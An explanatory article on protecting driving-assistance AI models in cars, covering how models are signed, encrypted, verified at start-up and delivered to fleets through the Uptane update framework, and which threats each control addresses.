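# Protecting the AI models in vehicles during transfer, adaptation and use

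## How does a model get into a car, and who could interfere with it?

Driver-assistance and automated-driving systems depend on machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from examples rather than rules written by an engineer. A perception model, for example, takes in camera images and lists what is on the road. Carmakers and their suppliers train these models in data centres, install them in vehicles and replace them many times over a vehicle's life, often through an over-the-air update, which arrives by radio without a workshop visit. Protecting a model involves making sure that the car runs the version its maker approved, that nobody copies the model without permission, and that somebody notices when it no longer suits the roads where the car is driven.

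Engineers call the learned numbers weights. Suppose one small part of a pedestrian detector scores a patch of the image 0.9 for "upright shape" and 0.2 for "wheels". It multiplies these scores by the weights 1.5 and −2 and adds the results, which gives 1.35 − 0.40 = 0.95. Anything above 0.5 counts as a pedestrian. If the first weight were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the sum would be 0.05, and the detector would miss the same person. A large driving model has billions of weights, stored in one or more ordinary files that must reach the car intact.

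### From the data centre to the road and back

Consider an imaginary pedestrian detector for a family car sold in Norway. Its developers would probably start from a pre-trained base, a model that somebody else has already trained on a broad collection of scenes. A current example is Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA that is three times the size of its 10-billion-weight predecessors. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and the licence allows carmakers and suppliers to adapt it and sell what they make from it. NVIDIA reports more than 500,000 downloads for the Alpamayo family. At this first step, the original developer, the hosting site and everyone who has downloaded a copy hold the files.

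The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data so that the model suits its new setting. Our detector has to learn the height and lens of this car's cameras, and what a pedestrian in a dark coat looks like in a Norwegian December. Who holds the files at this stage depends on the contract. When the supplier Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, ended their joint development of a driver-assistance system, both kept access to the shared intellectual property and data, according to Volkswagen Group's *Bosch and CARIAD deliver Level 2 driving system for the mass market*. Part of that data came from up to 1,500 delivery, leasing and service vehicles in daily use. When two companies have access, someone could get at the material through the staff or servers of either one.

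The adapted model is often too big for the car. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that one 10-billion-weight driving model needs 21.52 GB of memory, while common consumer graphics cards have 12 to 16 GB. Those are desktop cards, not vehicle chips, but the weights take up the same space on either. Ten billion weights fill 20 GB at two bytes each and 10 GB at one byte each. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning, which removes some weights, both shrink the model but lose some accuracy. Distillation instead trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". NVIDIA's *LLM Info* presents the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in the cloud, while their compact students run on the company's vehicle computer. Finally, compilation turns the small model into a form that one particular chip can run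 quickly. Whoever did the fine-tuning ends up with several versions of the model, and only the last goes to the car.

The model is then signed and delivered to the car. Uptane, an open standard for software updates in ground vehicles, describes a common way to divide this work. Its example is brake software, but a file of model weights can be delivered the same way. The tier-1 supplier (a firm that sells finished components directly to the carmaker) signs the file and sends it to the carmaker with the signature. The carmaker stores both in what the standard calls the Image repository, and may also encrypt the file before sending it out. A separate server, the Director, instructs each electronic control unit (ECU), one of the computers in the vehicle, which file to install. A main ECU in the car then downloads the file, verifies the signatures and passes the file to the computer that needs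 it.

From this moment, a copy of the model sits inside a machine that belongs to a customer. Tesla's fourth-generation Autopilot computer is an example of how a manufacturer can protect that copy. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues took the computer apart and found that it downloads its weights in encrypted form, receives the key separately, and decrypts the weights only inside the protected memory of the chip's neural-network processor.

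Once the detector is in use, the car starts to collect training data for the next version. In the programme described in Volkswagen Group's *Learning from Data*, emergency braking, a manual full stop or a sudden swerve can trigger an upload of camera images, sensor detections, speed and steering angle if the customer has consented. The programme was planned to cover about 40 European countries from January 2026, according to CleanTechnica's reprint of the release, *Learning from Data* (2026). The carmaker then holds the images, and its engineers look for cases the model got wrong, correct the labels, retrain the model and send out a new version. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls this loop the data flywheel and reports that Tesla's version had taken in more than nine billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. The loop matters for security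 because it makes customers' cars, which the manufacturer does not control, a source of training data.

### Hashes, signatures and encryption in small numbers

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in the usual text encoding, yet the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A carmaker that has recorded the hash of a weights file can later check whether any weight has changed. An attacker who replaces the file can also compute a new hash, so the recorded hash needs protection too.

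A digital signature lets the car check that a file came from the signer and has not been altered. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a classic signature scheme, suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The car raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. If someone altered the file so that its hash became 5, the two numbers would not match and the car would reject the file. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

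Symmetric encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock data. For example, if the key is 7, adding 7 to each digit of 429 and dropping the tens gives 196. Subtracting 7 from each digit, and adding 10 to any negative result, restores 429. This kind of encryption is fast, but both ends need the same key. Public-key encryption avoids this by using one key that the receiver publishes and another that it keeps secret. If a car publishes the numbers 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret, a server can send it the key 7 by computing 7³ = 343, dividing by 55 and transmitting the remainder, 13. Only the holder of 27 can turn 13 back into 7, by raising it to the 27th power and again taking the remainder. Because public-key methods are slow on large files, designers usually encrypt the model's weights with a symmetric key, then encrypt that key with the car's public key. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that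 Tesla's system combines the two methods this way, though with different mathematics.

None of this encryption proves where a file came from. Anyone can get the car's public key, so a stranger can encrypt a harmful model for that car, and the car will decrypt it without error. Simple symmetric encryption does not reveal tampering either. Someone who intercepts 196 can change it to 296, which changes the hidden number from 429 to 529, without knowing the key. Better schemes attach an authentication code that exposes such a change, but the code proves only that its maker held the shared key, and more than one party holds it. For this reason, Uptane's *Best Practices* warn that symmetric ECU keys increase the attack surface, since the Director server needs online access to them.

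A signature has the opposite weakness, because it does not keep the file secret. In the signing example, the file travelled unencrypted with the number 16 attached, so anyone along the way could have read it and kept a copy. That is acceptable for much vehicle software. Secure boot, the start-up sequence in which a car's computer verifies each piece of software before running it, typically checks authenticity and integrity but lets the software remain unencrypted (Medam and Bruce, 2026, *Automotive HSMs*). A carmaker that regards its weights as a trade secret needs both encryption and a signature. Tesla therefore encrypts the key to the weights and signs the message that carries it.

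### Why a weights file is not quite like other software

An engineer can look for a fault in ordinary software by reading the source code, but a model's weights file is a long series of numbers. Jain, Tihanyi and Ferrag (2024), in *Securing Tomorrow's Smart Cities*, count this opacity among the obstacles to verifying the security of learned models in connected vehicles. A reviewer who opens the file of our pedestrian detector cannot tell whether the model overlooks people on crutches, or whether somebody has planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input). The reviewer has to run the model on test cases, and can find only the faults that those cases provoke.

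Hashes are also less informative than they seem, because harmless steps change them. Quantization rewrites the weights, which produces a new file with a new hash. Compilation also produces a new file and hash, but less predictably. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, the company's compiler times several ways of running each layer and picks the fastest, so random variation in the timings can lead to different choices on successive runs. Separate builds of one model therefore typically don't return bit-identical results, according to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, although developers can force the compiler to repeat its earlier choices. In *Deterministic TensorRT optimization*, domagoj.krivosic, a user of NVIDIA's vehicle platform, reported compiling the same model twice in a row and getting two files of different sizes, though this is one person's experience with an old version. By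 default, a compiled model is only sure to work on the chip model and software version it was built for, so a carmaker with two generations of computer on the road will have at least two files, and two hashes, for what it regards as one model.

The carmaker cannot use a hash to link the compiled file in the car to the full-size model that the engineers tested, because any conversion, faithful or malicious, produces a new hash. The carmaker therefore has to test and sign the converted file itself, and keep a record of how it was made.

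### Who could interfere, and what each could reach

Regulation No. 155 from UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes vehicle rules used by many countries, lists threats that manufacturers must consider. The list concerns vehicle software in general, but most of it also applies to model weights.

An outsider on the network can reach little besides the car's connection. Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025), in *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, tested the mobile-network link of Tesla's Model 3 and Cybertruck and found it open to IMSI catching, which reveals the identity number of the car's SIM, and to hijacking by a rogue base station. An attacker who hijacks the link might read an unencrypted update, slow it down or block it. They might also keep sending the car an old but correctly signed update while a newer one exists, which is known in Uptane as a freeze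 attack. But controlling the link does not give the attacker a signing key, so a car that checks signatures properly will reject an altered model.

A signature does not stop a compromised supplier, because the supplier can tamper with a model before anyone signs it. UNECE lists this case, in which someone manipulates software before the update and the update process itself works as intended. Bosch says it has orders for its driver-assistance software from vehicle manufacturers around the world. A tampered model from a supplier of that size could reach several brands at once, with a valid signature on every copy. Uptane explicitly excludes supply-chain compromise from its scope. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a talk from the testing company DEKRA, Wallace Ruiz recommends vetting suppliers and keeping a bill of materials that records which models and data went into a product.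 Such a record helps to trace a bad component afterwards, but it does not by itself reveal that the component is bad.

The damage a thief can do with a stolen signing key depends on which key it is. Under Uptane, small ECUs may perform only "partial verification", which skips the information in the Image repository. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* points out that a thief could make those ECUs install malicious software if he has the key that the Director uses to approve files and can send messages on the car's internal network. ECUs that check both repositories would not accept the software based on that key alone. Medam and Bruce describe a similar separation in hardware, with different root keys for the chip vendor and the carmaker, so that a break-in at one company does not expose the other's secrets.

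A person with physical access, who may well be the car's owner, can remove a computer and work on it at home for months. Kühnapfel and colleagues did this with the Tesla board. They disturbed the power supply of its security processor so that it accepted their own root certificate, the first link in the chain of signatures that decides what may run. They could also extract the key that protects the weights, though the chip's own root key seemed to stay safe. Altering a model this way affects one car at a time, which limits the danger. That limit doesn't apply to copying, because a whole fleet may run the same weights and a thief then needs only one car.

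The contributor of poisoned data supplies misleading examples, such as scenes in which pedestrians carry the wrong label, and hopes that training will turn them into wrong behaviour. If it does, the carmaker's own pipeline delivers the fault, under the carmaker's signature, to every car that receives the next version, although the attacker never touches a file that goes to a car. He has less control than the other four, since engineers select and relabel much of the data before they use it. Wallace Ruiz lists the threat without citing a case from a production car. Even so, the threat table in Regulation No. 155 has no entry for training data, which is a notable gap. The nearest entry covers falsified driving records such as mileage.

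### Three separate failures

A model in a car faces three separate problems. Someone may alter it, someone may copy it, or the world around it may change while the model stays exactly as its makers signed it. Copying leaves the original working, so the loss falls on the carmaker, at least until the thief studies the copy for weaknesses. Engineers call the third problem drift, meaning a change in the inputs or in the right answers to them. If Norway introduced a new kind of electric scooter, for example, our detector might mistake its riders for stationary pedestrians, and every signature check would still succeed.

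Each failure needs its own control. Alteration has two rows in the table because a signature protects a file only after signing. Among the controls, a hardware security module is an isolated part of a chip that stores keys and computes with them, and anti-rollback is a rule that stops a car from reinstalling an old version.

| Failure | Likely source | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered after signing, or swapped for an old version | Outsider on the network; person with physical access | Signature check at installation and at each start; anti-rollback |
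| Altered before signing, or signed with a stolen key | Compromised supplier; contributor of poisoned data; holder of a signing key | Checks on suppliers and training data; tests of the finished model; signing keys in hardware security modules, with approval split between several keys |
| Copied | Outsider on the network; person with physical access; compromised supplier | Encryption in transit and in storage; decryption only in protected memory; limits on who may access the files during development |
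| Intact but no longer fits the world | New vehicles, signs, weather or regions | Monitoring of inputs and outputs; fresh data; retraining |

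## How can a car check that a model is genuine and unaltered?

A model usually arrives as a folder of files. Our Norwegian pedestrian detector might consist of two weights files and a configuration file, which holds settings such as the image size and the threshold score above which something counts as a pedestrian. In the earlier example, a person scored 0.95 and the threshold was 0.5. If somebody raises the threshold to 0.99, the detector misses that person even though every weight is still correct. A useful check therefore has to cover the whole folder.

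### One signature for many files

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) provides a way to check that a model of any type or size is genuine and unaltered. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, and engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the work. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts: a manifest, which lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, and a digital signature over that list.

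To sign our detector, the publisher hashes each of the three files, writes their names and hashes into the manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The signed manifest goes into a small separate file, so the model is unchanged. The receiver hashes the three files again, compares the hashes with those in the manifest, and verifies the manifest's signature with the public key. If one weight has changed, its file's hash no longer matches the manifest, and if an attacker also updates the manifest, the signature becomes invalid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small language model. Verification failed with a signature mismatch when the configuration file was missing.

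Signing each file separately would be simpler, but somebody could then combine files from different versions. For example, weights from March and a configuration file from June would both have valid signatures, even if nobody had tested them together. Hashing the whole folder as one block would prevent that, but changing one setting would mean hashing all the weights again. With a manifest, the publisher hashes only the changed file and signs the new list.

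The format protects only the files the publisher lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open model-sharing sites often sign only the weights and treat templates and configuration files as material that anyone may edit later. The paper's attack uses these unsigned files. Signing the full bundle and checking it at the time of use would stop the attack.

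Even a complete bundle leaves out the software that runs the model. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) points out that a model file can stay identical while the programs that load it change. The tool it describes records the versions of selected software packages alongside the file's hash and checks both before loading the model. It is a Python library, not a vehicle product, but cars have the same problem, because an update to the software around a model could change its outputs without changing its weights.

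### Whose key, and who watches it

A receiver also needs a reason to trust the public key. OMS lets the publisher choose among four arrangements: a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a public authority, or a certificate from an authority run by the carmaker. With a bare key, the receiver has to obtain the public key by some safe route. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named person or company, and in a self-signed certificate that statement comes from the key's owner. A certificate authority vouches for many signers, so the receiver has to trust only the authority.

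The fourth arrangement is called, slightly misleadingly, keyless signing. A developer or an automated training job logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore, an open-source signing project, issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a record of signing events that others can inspect. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log helps a company notice a rogue insider who releases a model in its name. Somebody at the company has to read the log for this to work, and by then the model has already been signed. The log entry also lets a receiver verify the model long after the certificate has expired.

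Sigstore recommends keyless signing by default, but it suits a data centre better than a car. Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that keyless verification has to reach the public log service, so computers without an outside connection need ordinary keys or certificates. The same applies to a car in an underground garage. A carmaker could reasonably use keyless signing while it develops the model, perhaps with a private log that competitors can't read, and use certificates in the vehicle.

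NVIDIA is the most visible user of OMS. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. In the instructions' example, the user downloads a dashcam model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs a free checking program. The certificate also comes from NGC, so a careful carmaker would confirm it by another route in case an attacker controls NGC's server. The signing commitment covers only NGC, but developers can get the Alpamayo driving models from Hugging Face.

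Publishers have adopted signing faster than users have adopted verification. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend verifying a model when it reaches a sharing site, when somebody selects it for an application, and when it becomes the starting point for another model. Kliukovkin finds that enforcement is still manual on the servers that download and run models. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models automatically compares checksums, which reveals a damaged download, but leaves the signature check to the user. All of this evidence comes from servers, and none of these sources describes a vehicle that verifies an OMS signature.

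### From the root key to the weights

Cars have their own system for signed software, which can also carry model files. Medam and Bruce describe how the carmaker uses a root key to approve intermediate keys, perhaps one for each product line, and these sign the software. The signature covers both the software and a manifest with its version, the ECU it is meant for and a counter to prevent rollback. The car verifies the root key's signature on the intermediate key and then the intermediate key's signature on the package. If a thief steals the intermediate key, the carmaker can revoke it and approve a new one without replacing the root key in every car.

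The car needs only the public half of the root key, which is not secret, but an attacker who can replace it with their own public key can sign anything and have the car accept it. Kühnapfel and colleagues did much the same on the Tesla board when they made it accept their own root certificate. Carmakers therefore keep such keys under the control of a hardware security module (HSM). The main processor sends the HSM a request, for example to verify a signature, and receives only the result. The HSM also restricts each key to its purpose, so a program cannot use the key for checking start-up software to do anything else.

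HSMs differ in how well they keep other software out. Medam and Bruce distinguish a separate processor with its own memory, an isolated region that shares some circuits with the rest of the chip, and a protected mode on an ordinary processor core. The separate processor is the most isolated and the most expensive. The protected mode is cheaper, but it depends more on correct configuration, and a software bug can do more damage.

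Secure boot uses these keys each time the computer starts. The first instructions are stored in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. They use the HSM to verify the bootloader, a small program that starts the rest of the software. The bootloader verifies the operating system, which then verifies the applications. An attacker who rewrites the storage chip therefore cannot simply insert their own program.

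This chain normally ends with the applications. The weights are data that an application opens later and copies into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) or neural-network chip. Unless the designers add a check, a car can start with genuine software and then load altered weights. The application that loads the model is the natural place for that check, because secure boot has already verified the application. The main processor or GPU can hash the gigabytes of weights, so that the HSM, which has little memory and computing power, only has to verify the signature on a short manifest.

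### Checking ten gigabytes

If a car's computer hashes 2 GB a second, a 10 GB model takes 5 seconds. That delay doesn't matter during an overnight update, but it does if the driver has just started the car and emergency braking depends on the model. Some computers are much slower. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that a language model of about 8.6 GB took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the method. At that rate, a 10 GB model would take about 30 seconds.

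A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the car check one part of a file at a time. Suppose we split the 10 GB into blocks of 1 MB. The hashes of these 10,000 blocks are the leaves of the tree. We join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 5,000 hashes, then 2,500, then 1,250, and so on. If a level has an odd number of hashes, we add a filler. After 14 rounds, one hash remains. This is the root, and the carmaker signs it.

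To check one block, the car hashes it, combines the result with the stored hash of the neighbouring block, and hashes the pair. It repeats this with each further stored hash until it reaches the root. If the final value equals the signed root, the block is genuine. Hashing the block takes half a millisecond at 2 GB a second. The rest of the check takes 14 more hashes and uses 14 stored values of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total.

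A hash tree helps when the car loads the model piece by piece and checks each piece on arrival, or when an update replaces only a few blocks. It doesn't reduce the work of checking the whole file, since the car still has to hash every block. Checking a random sample of blocks at every start takes less work but is less reliable. If an attacker has altered one block out of 10,000, a sample of 100 blocks has only a 1% chance of including it. If the attacker has altered 100 blocks, the chance of catching at least one is about 64%. An attacker may need to change only a few well-chosen weights, so sampling can't replace a full check.

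Hashing a model file while it downloads can add much less time than checking it afterwards. In Kliukovkin's tests on a cloud server with 32 GB of memory, hashing a 140 GB file during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, because the disk and network limited the speed and the processor had spare capacity. A separate check after the download added 53%, because the server had to read the whole file from disk again. For a 14 GB file, which fitted in memory, the separate check added only 7%. The percentages will differ in a car, but hashing during the download should still save time for the same reason. A check at installation can't detect changes made to the file later.

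For repeated checks, Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the model on the GPU. Ordinary hashing processes a file in order because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry instead gives each of many GPU threads a block of 8,192 bytes and combines the results in a hash tree. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of handling a model whose layers are scattered across GPU memory. Copying the layers together first doubles the memory needed, which would be a serious drawback in a car. Hashing each layer separately needs little extra memory but is usually the slowest. Hashing the scattered layers in place was the fastest in most tests and needed only 54 MB extra for the largest model.

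That last version ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor. The figure of 269 is for SHA-3, a hash method that the comparison processor had no special circuits for. With SHA-256, which modern processors do accelerate, the same GPU was at most about 30 times as fast, and a data-centre GPU reached 52 times. Sentry took about 9 milliseconds to sign a result containing a single hash. The tests used NVIDIA workstation and data-centre GPUs, not the smaller chips in vehicles, which have to run the driving model at the same time.

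Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar design at Intel. It also uses hash trees on the GPU, but aims to work with chips from several makers and to re-check only the parts of a model that have changed. They state that it cuts the check of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but give no measured times. It is also unclear where the starting figure of several minutes comes from, because their estimate of 50 to 100 hours for hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB on a processor works out at 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. Having the hardware itself certify the result would depend on future Intel technology. Sentry shows that GPUs can hash models quickly, but neither team tested its design in a car, so neither paper shows how long the check would take there.

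### Linking signatures when the weights change

The base-model maker's signature matches nothing that the car receives, because the supplier's fine-tuning and the carmaker's conversion each change the hash.

The companies can link their signatures by signing a statement about each step. The supplier states that it took the model with hash A, trained it on a named dataset and obtained the model with hash B. The carmaker states that it converted that model with a named tool and settings and obtained the model with hash C. The car needs only the carmaker's signature on C, but an investigator can trace C back to A and see who was responsible for each change. Sharif proposes a signed chain of this kind, from the training data to the model's outputs, in an individual draft that has been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force but is not a standard.

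Such statements can be false, because a dishonest converter can insert a backdoor and sign the result as a faithful copy of B. To catch this, someone else has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether that is possible for 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized language models on Hugging Face. The source material was available for 148 of them, but none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler settings and type of processor. The file format has no field for this information.

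In Liu and Tsai's trial with eight files from four collections, the published descriptions were not enough to reproduce the main quantized files. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each group of weights, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on PC-type processors and five on Arm processors. One compiler setting gave identical results on all the machines they tested and raised the model's prediction error by only 0.06%. Accepting small differences as rounding noise would be riskier than requiring an exact match, because a carefully placed change can be just as small.

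These are language models for ordinary computers, but a carmaker has the same problem because NVIDIA's compiler varies from run to run. A carmaker that wants an outside laboratory to confirm the conversion should save the compiler's choices and list their hash in the signed statement, along with the hashes of the source model, the tool and any data used to tune the quantization.

Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, since the laboratory would need the supplier's training data and a lot of computing time. But a fine-tuned model can still be partly linked to its base model. Developers often freeze some layers and train only the rest, and Sentry's separate hash for each layer can then prove that the frozen layers still match the base model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the base weights unchanged and stores the changes as a small set of additional weights, so the original signature on the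 base stays valid as long as nobody merges the two. Once the carmaker quantizes the whole model, neither check works, which leaves only the signed statement.

### What can still go wrong behind a valid signature

A stolen signing key defeats all of these checks, because a model the thief signs with it passes just as a genuine one would. Medam and Bruce list reusing one key across several product lines as a common mistake, since a single theft then affects them all. Carmakers commonly keep signing keys in their own HSMs, which should prevent the keys from being copied. But someone who breaks into the signing server may still be able to request signatures without seeing the key. Uptane limits the damage by dividing approval among several keys.

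An attacker may not need a key, since every model the carmaker has ever signed carries a valid signature. He could send the car last year's detector, or one the carmaker made for a van with cameras mounted half a metre higher. Kliukovkin therefore recommends that the receiver check the model's name and version as well as the signer. In a car, the manifest can include the vehicle type and camera set, and the car can use a counter in protected memory to reject old versions.

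The file can also change after it is checked and before it is used. If a program hashes the weights on the storage drive and then reopens the file to load it, an attacker who already controls other software in the car can swap the file in between. Hashing the same copy that the model will run from prevents this swap, and Sentry comes close to this by checking the weights after they reach GPU memory. Someone who can write to that memory could still alter the weights later, although Spoczynski and Melara claim that checking on the GPU eliminates the gap. Some designs therefore repeat the check while the car is driving.

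As with the compromised supplier, a signature cannot help if the model was bad before anyone signed it. The culprit can also be an insider. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Repeating the conversion wouldn't help either, since a poisoned model stays poisoned even when the conversion is untampered.

A carmaker must also decide what the car should do when a check fails. Kliukovkin argues that a server should refuse to start the model, even if the signature is merely missing, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete it. He accepts that this lets the attacker keep the service offline. A car that refused to start a model could lose emergency braking. A carmaker can reduce that risk if the car keeps the previous model until the new one has passed, which is possible when updates first go to a separate area of storage.

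### Signatures that have to last twenty years

Cars stay on the road for 10 to 20 years, so a model signature in a car built in 2026 may still matter in 2046. Both RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that many newer systems use depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a computer could work out a carmaker's private key from the public one and use it to sign any model. Hashes are far less vulnerable to quantum computers, so manifests and hash trees could stay much as they are, but they would need to be signed with a new method.

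These post-quantum signatures are larger than common elliptic-curve signatures, which take 64 bytes. The smallest version of ML-DSA, a scheme that the American standards agency NIST adopted in 2024, has a 2,420-byte signature and a 1,312-byte public key. Together they are less than a millionth of the size of a 10 GB model. Their size matters more for the HSM, which may have fixed slots for short keys and circuits built for older algorithms. Medam and Bruce warn that larger keys and slower verification could strain its memory and delay the car's start-up.

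A software update can enable the application that loads the weights to verify a new kind of signature, but it cannot change the read-only code at the bottom of secure boot. If that code accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker who can forge them could replace the bootloader and then everything above it, including the program that checks the weights. Carmakers therefore have to choose which signatures the read-only code will accept before they build the car. Medam and Bruce suggest leaving spare capacity in the hardware and using both an old and a new kind of signature during the transition. The car would have to require both, because otherwise an attacker could forge only the weaker one.

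## How are model updates delivered to a fleet safely?

A valid signature does not stop an attacker from misusing a genuine file, such as last year's detector or one made for a van. Suppose the maker of our Norwegian car has released version 12 of the pedestrian detector because version 11 often missed people in dark coats. In a rollback attack, the attacker makes a car that runs version 12 reinstall version 11. In a freeze attack, he stops a car that runs version 11 from ever receiving version 12. He might also let version 12 through but block the braking software that goes with it.

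The Update Framework, a general design for secure software updates, lists several such attacks on ordinary computers, including the delivery of a trusted file that the user did not want. It also warns against relying on a single key, because an attacker would then need to steal only that key. Uptane adapts the design to vehicles, where the carmaker must choose updates for dozens of computers, some of which are too weak to check more than one signature.

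### Two repositories and four roles

People run Uptane's Image repository, which holds the update files and signed statements about them, called metadata. They typically add files every two weeks or every month, so they can sign most of the metadata with offline keys, stored where the server can't access them, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. Uptane's other server, the Director, has to respond to any car at any hour, so it signs automatically with online keys that it can access.

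Each repository has four signing roles. The Targets role signs a list of files with their names, sizes and hashes. The Snapshot role signs a record of every Targets list's current version number, which stops an attacker from combining lists from different dates. The Timestamp role signs a short note that identifies the latest Snapshot, so the car can check for updates with a small download. The Root role signs the list of public keys for all four roles and can replace a stolen key.

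All metadata expires, which limits how long an attacker can keep offering an old release. Uptane's *Best Practices* suggests a year for Root metadata and about a day for the Director's other metadata. It also suggests requiring several signatures for the most powerful roles, for example from five of eight administrators for Root and with three of four keys for the Image repository's Targets role. Extra keys would not help the Director's online roles, because an intruder on the server could use all of them.

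### One detector on its way to one car

The carmaker has delegated to the detector's supplier the right to sign metadata for the supplier's own files only. For version 12, the supplier signs the detector's name, size and hash, the hardware it runs on, and a release counter. The carmaker confirms the hash by a second route, perhaps a video call with someone it knows at the supplier. It then adds the detector to the Image repository, tries it on a few reserved vehicles, and records in its inventory database that version 12 needs version 7 of the braking software.

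Meanwhile, each computer in the car prepares a version report. The report gives the name and hash of the installed file, the latest time available to the computer, any attack it has detected, and a number that changes with every update cycle. The computer signs the report with its own key. The main computer, which Uptane calls the Primary, combines the reports with the vehicle's identification number into a vehicle version manifest, signs it and sends it to the Director.

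The Director checks the signatures, compares the manifest with the inventory, and looks for repeated numbers that would suggest a replay. Our car has version 11 of the detector and version 6 of the braking software, so it needs two updates. The Director signs a Targets list that assigns each file to a computer, identified by serial number. It can also encrypt a file for the computer receiving it.

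The main ECU now performs what Uptane calls full verification:

1. It obtains the current time from a secure source.
2. It checks the Director's Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets metadata in that order. Each must have enough valid signatures, must not have expired, and must not have a lower version number than the metadata the car already holds.
3. If the Director lists a new file, the main ECU makes the same checks on the Image repository's metadata.
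4. It compares the two Targets lists. The detector's name, size and hash must agree, and so must the hardware list and release counter if the carmaker uses them.
5. It downloads the detector, stopping at the stated size so that an attacker cannot fill the storage with endless data, and compares the file's hash with the list.

The main ECU then passes the metadata and the detector to the perception computer, which makes its own checks in case someone has compromised the main ECU. It would recognize a detector meant for the van by the serial number and hardware list. The perception computer installs version 12 when it is safe, for example while the car is parked, and reports its new version in the next manifest.

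A weaker computer may use partial verification, which requires only the time and the Director's Targets list. In its minimal form, partial verification doesn't process Root metadata, so the computer has no secure way to replace a stolen key. A computer that runs a large driving model has more than enough power for full verification, but the small controllers that carry out its decisions, such as those for brakes or steering, may not have enough.

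### Counters that only rise

The release counter prevents rollback even if a thief controls the Director. If versions 11 and 12 of the detector both have counter 5, a car may switch between them. If version 12 has counter 6, a car that has installed it will not install version 11. The thief cannot change the counters in the Image repository, because changing them requires offline keys.

*Best Practices* recommends raising the counter whenever cars must not return to an earlier file. To go back deliberately, the carmaker then has to use the offline keys to sign the old file again with a higher counter. Giving every version the same counter would make it easy to withdraw a bad release, but *Best Practices* advises against this because a thief with the Director's keys could then reinstall any old version.

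Developers of ordinary software usually raise the counter because of a security flaw. But an attacker can also make a car more dangerous by reinstalling a detector that misses people in dark coats, even if its code has no security flaw. It would be sensible for carmakers to raise the counter for serious perception errors too.

### What a thief gains from each key

The table brings together the consequences that *Best Practices* describes and the checks in the standard that would still protect the car.

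| Stolen keys | What the thief can do | What still protects the car |
|---|---|---|
| The Director's online keys | Select genuine files that do not work together; install any software on a computer with partial verification, if he can also send messages on the car's internal network | Computers with full verification accept only files that the Image repository also lists; release counters block older versions |
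| Enough of one supplier's keys to sign for it | Sign a malicious file in the supplier's name | The file still has to enter the Image repository, and the Director has to select it |
| The supplier's keys, plus control of the Image repository with online Timestamp and Snapshot keys | Publish the malicious file at once | The Director has to select it |
| The same keys and the Director's online keys | Install malicious software on computers whose files the supplier may sign | Nothing in the update system |
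| Enough of the carmaker's offline Root or Targets keys for the Image repository | Approve altered files for any vehicle | Full verification also requires a matching entry from the Director |
| Those offline keys and the Director's online keys | Install any software on any computer that accepts updates | Nothing in the update system |
| The time server's key | Make valid metadata look expired, which blocks updates, or make expired metadata look valid, which permits a freeze attack | The car rejects times earlier than its previous update; the carmaker can replace the key through Root |
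| One computer's own key | Send false version reports and decrypt files meant for that computer | The damage stays within one car, unless several cars share a decryption key |

*Best Practices* treats the theft of the Image repository's keys as much more serious than the theft of the Director's, and warns that attackers could alter files undetected. The standard's own steps suggest a somewhat better outcome, because a computer with full verification would reject a file whose hash the Director had not signed. But if the Director automatically copies its hashes from the Image repository, it will sign the altered file's hash too, and the computer will accept the file.

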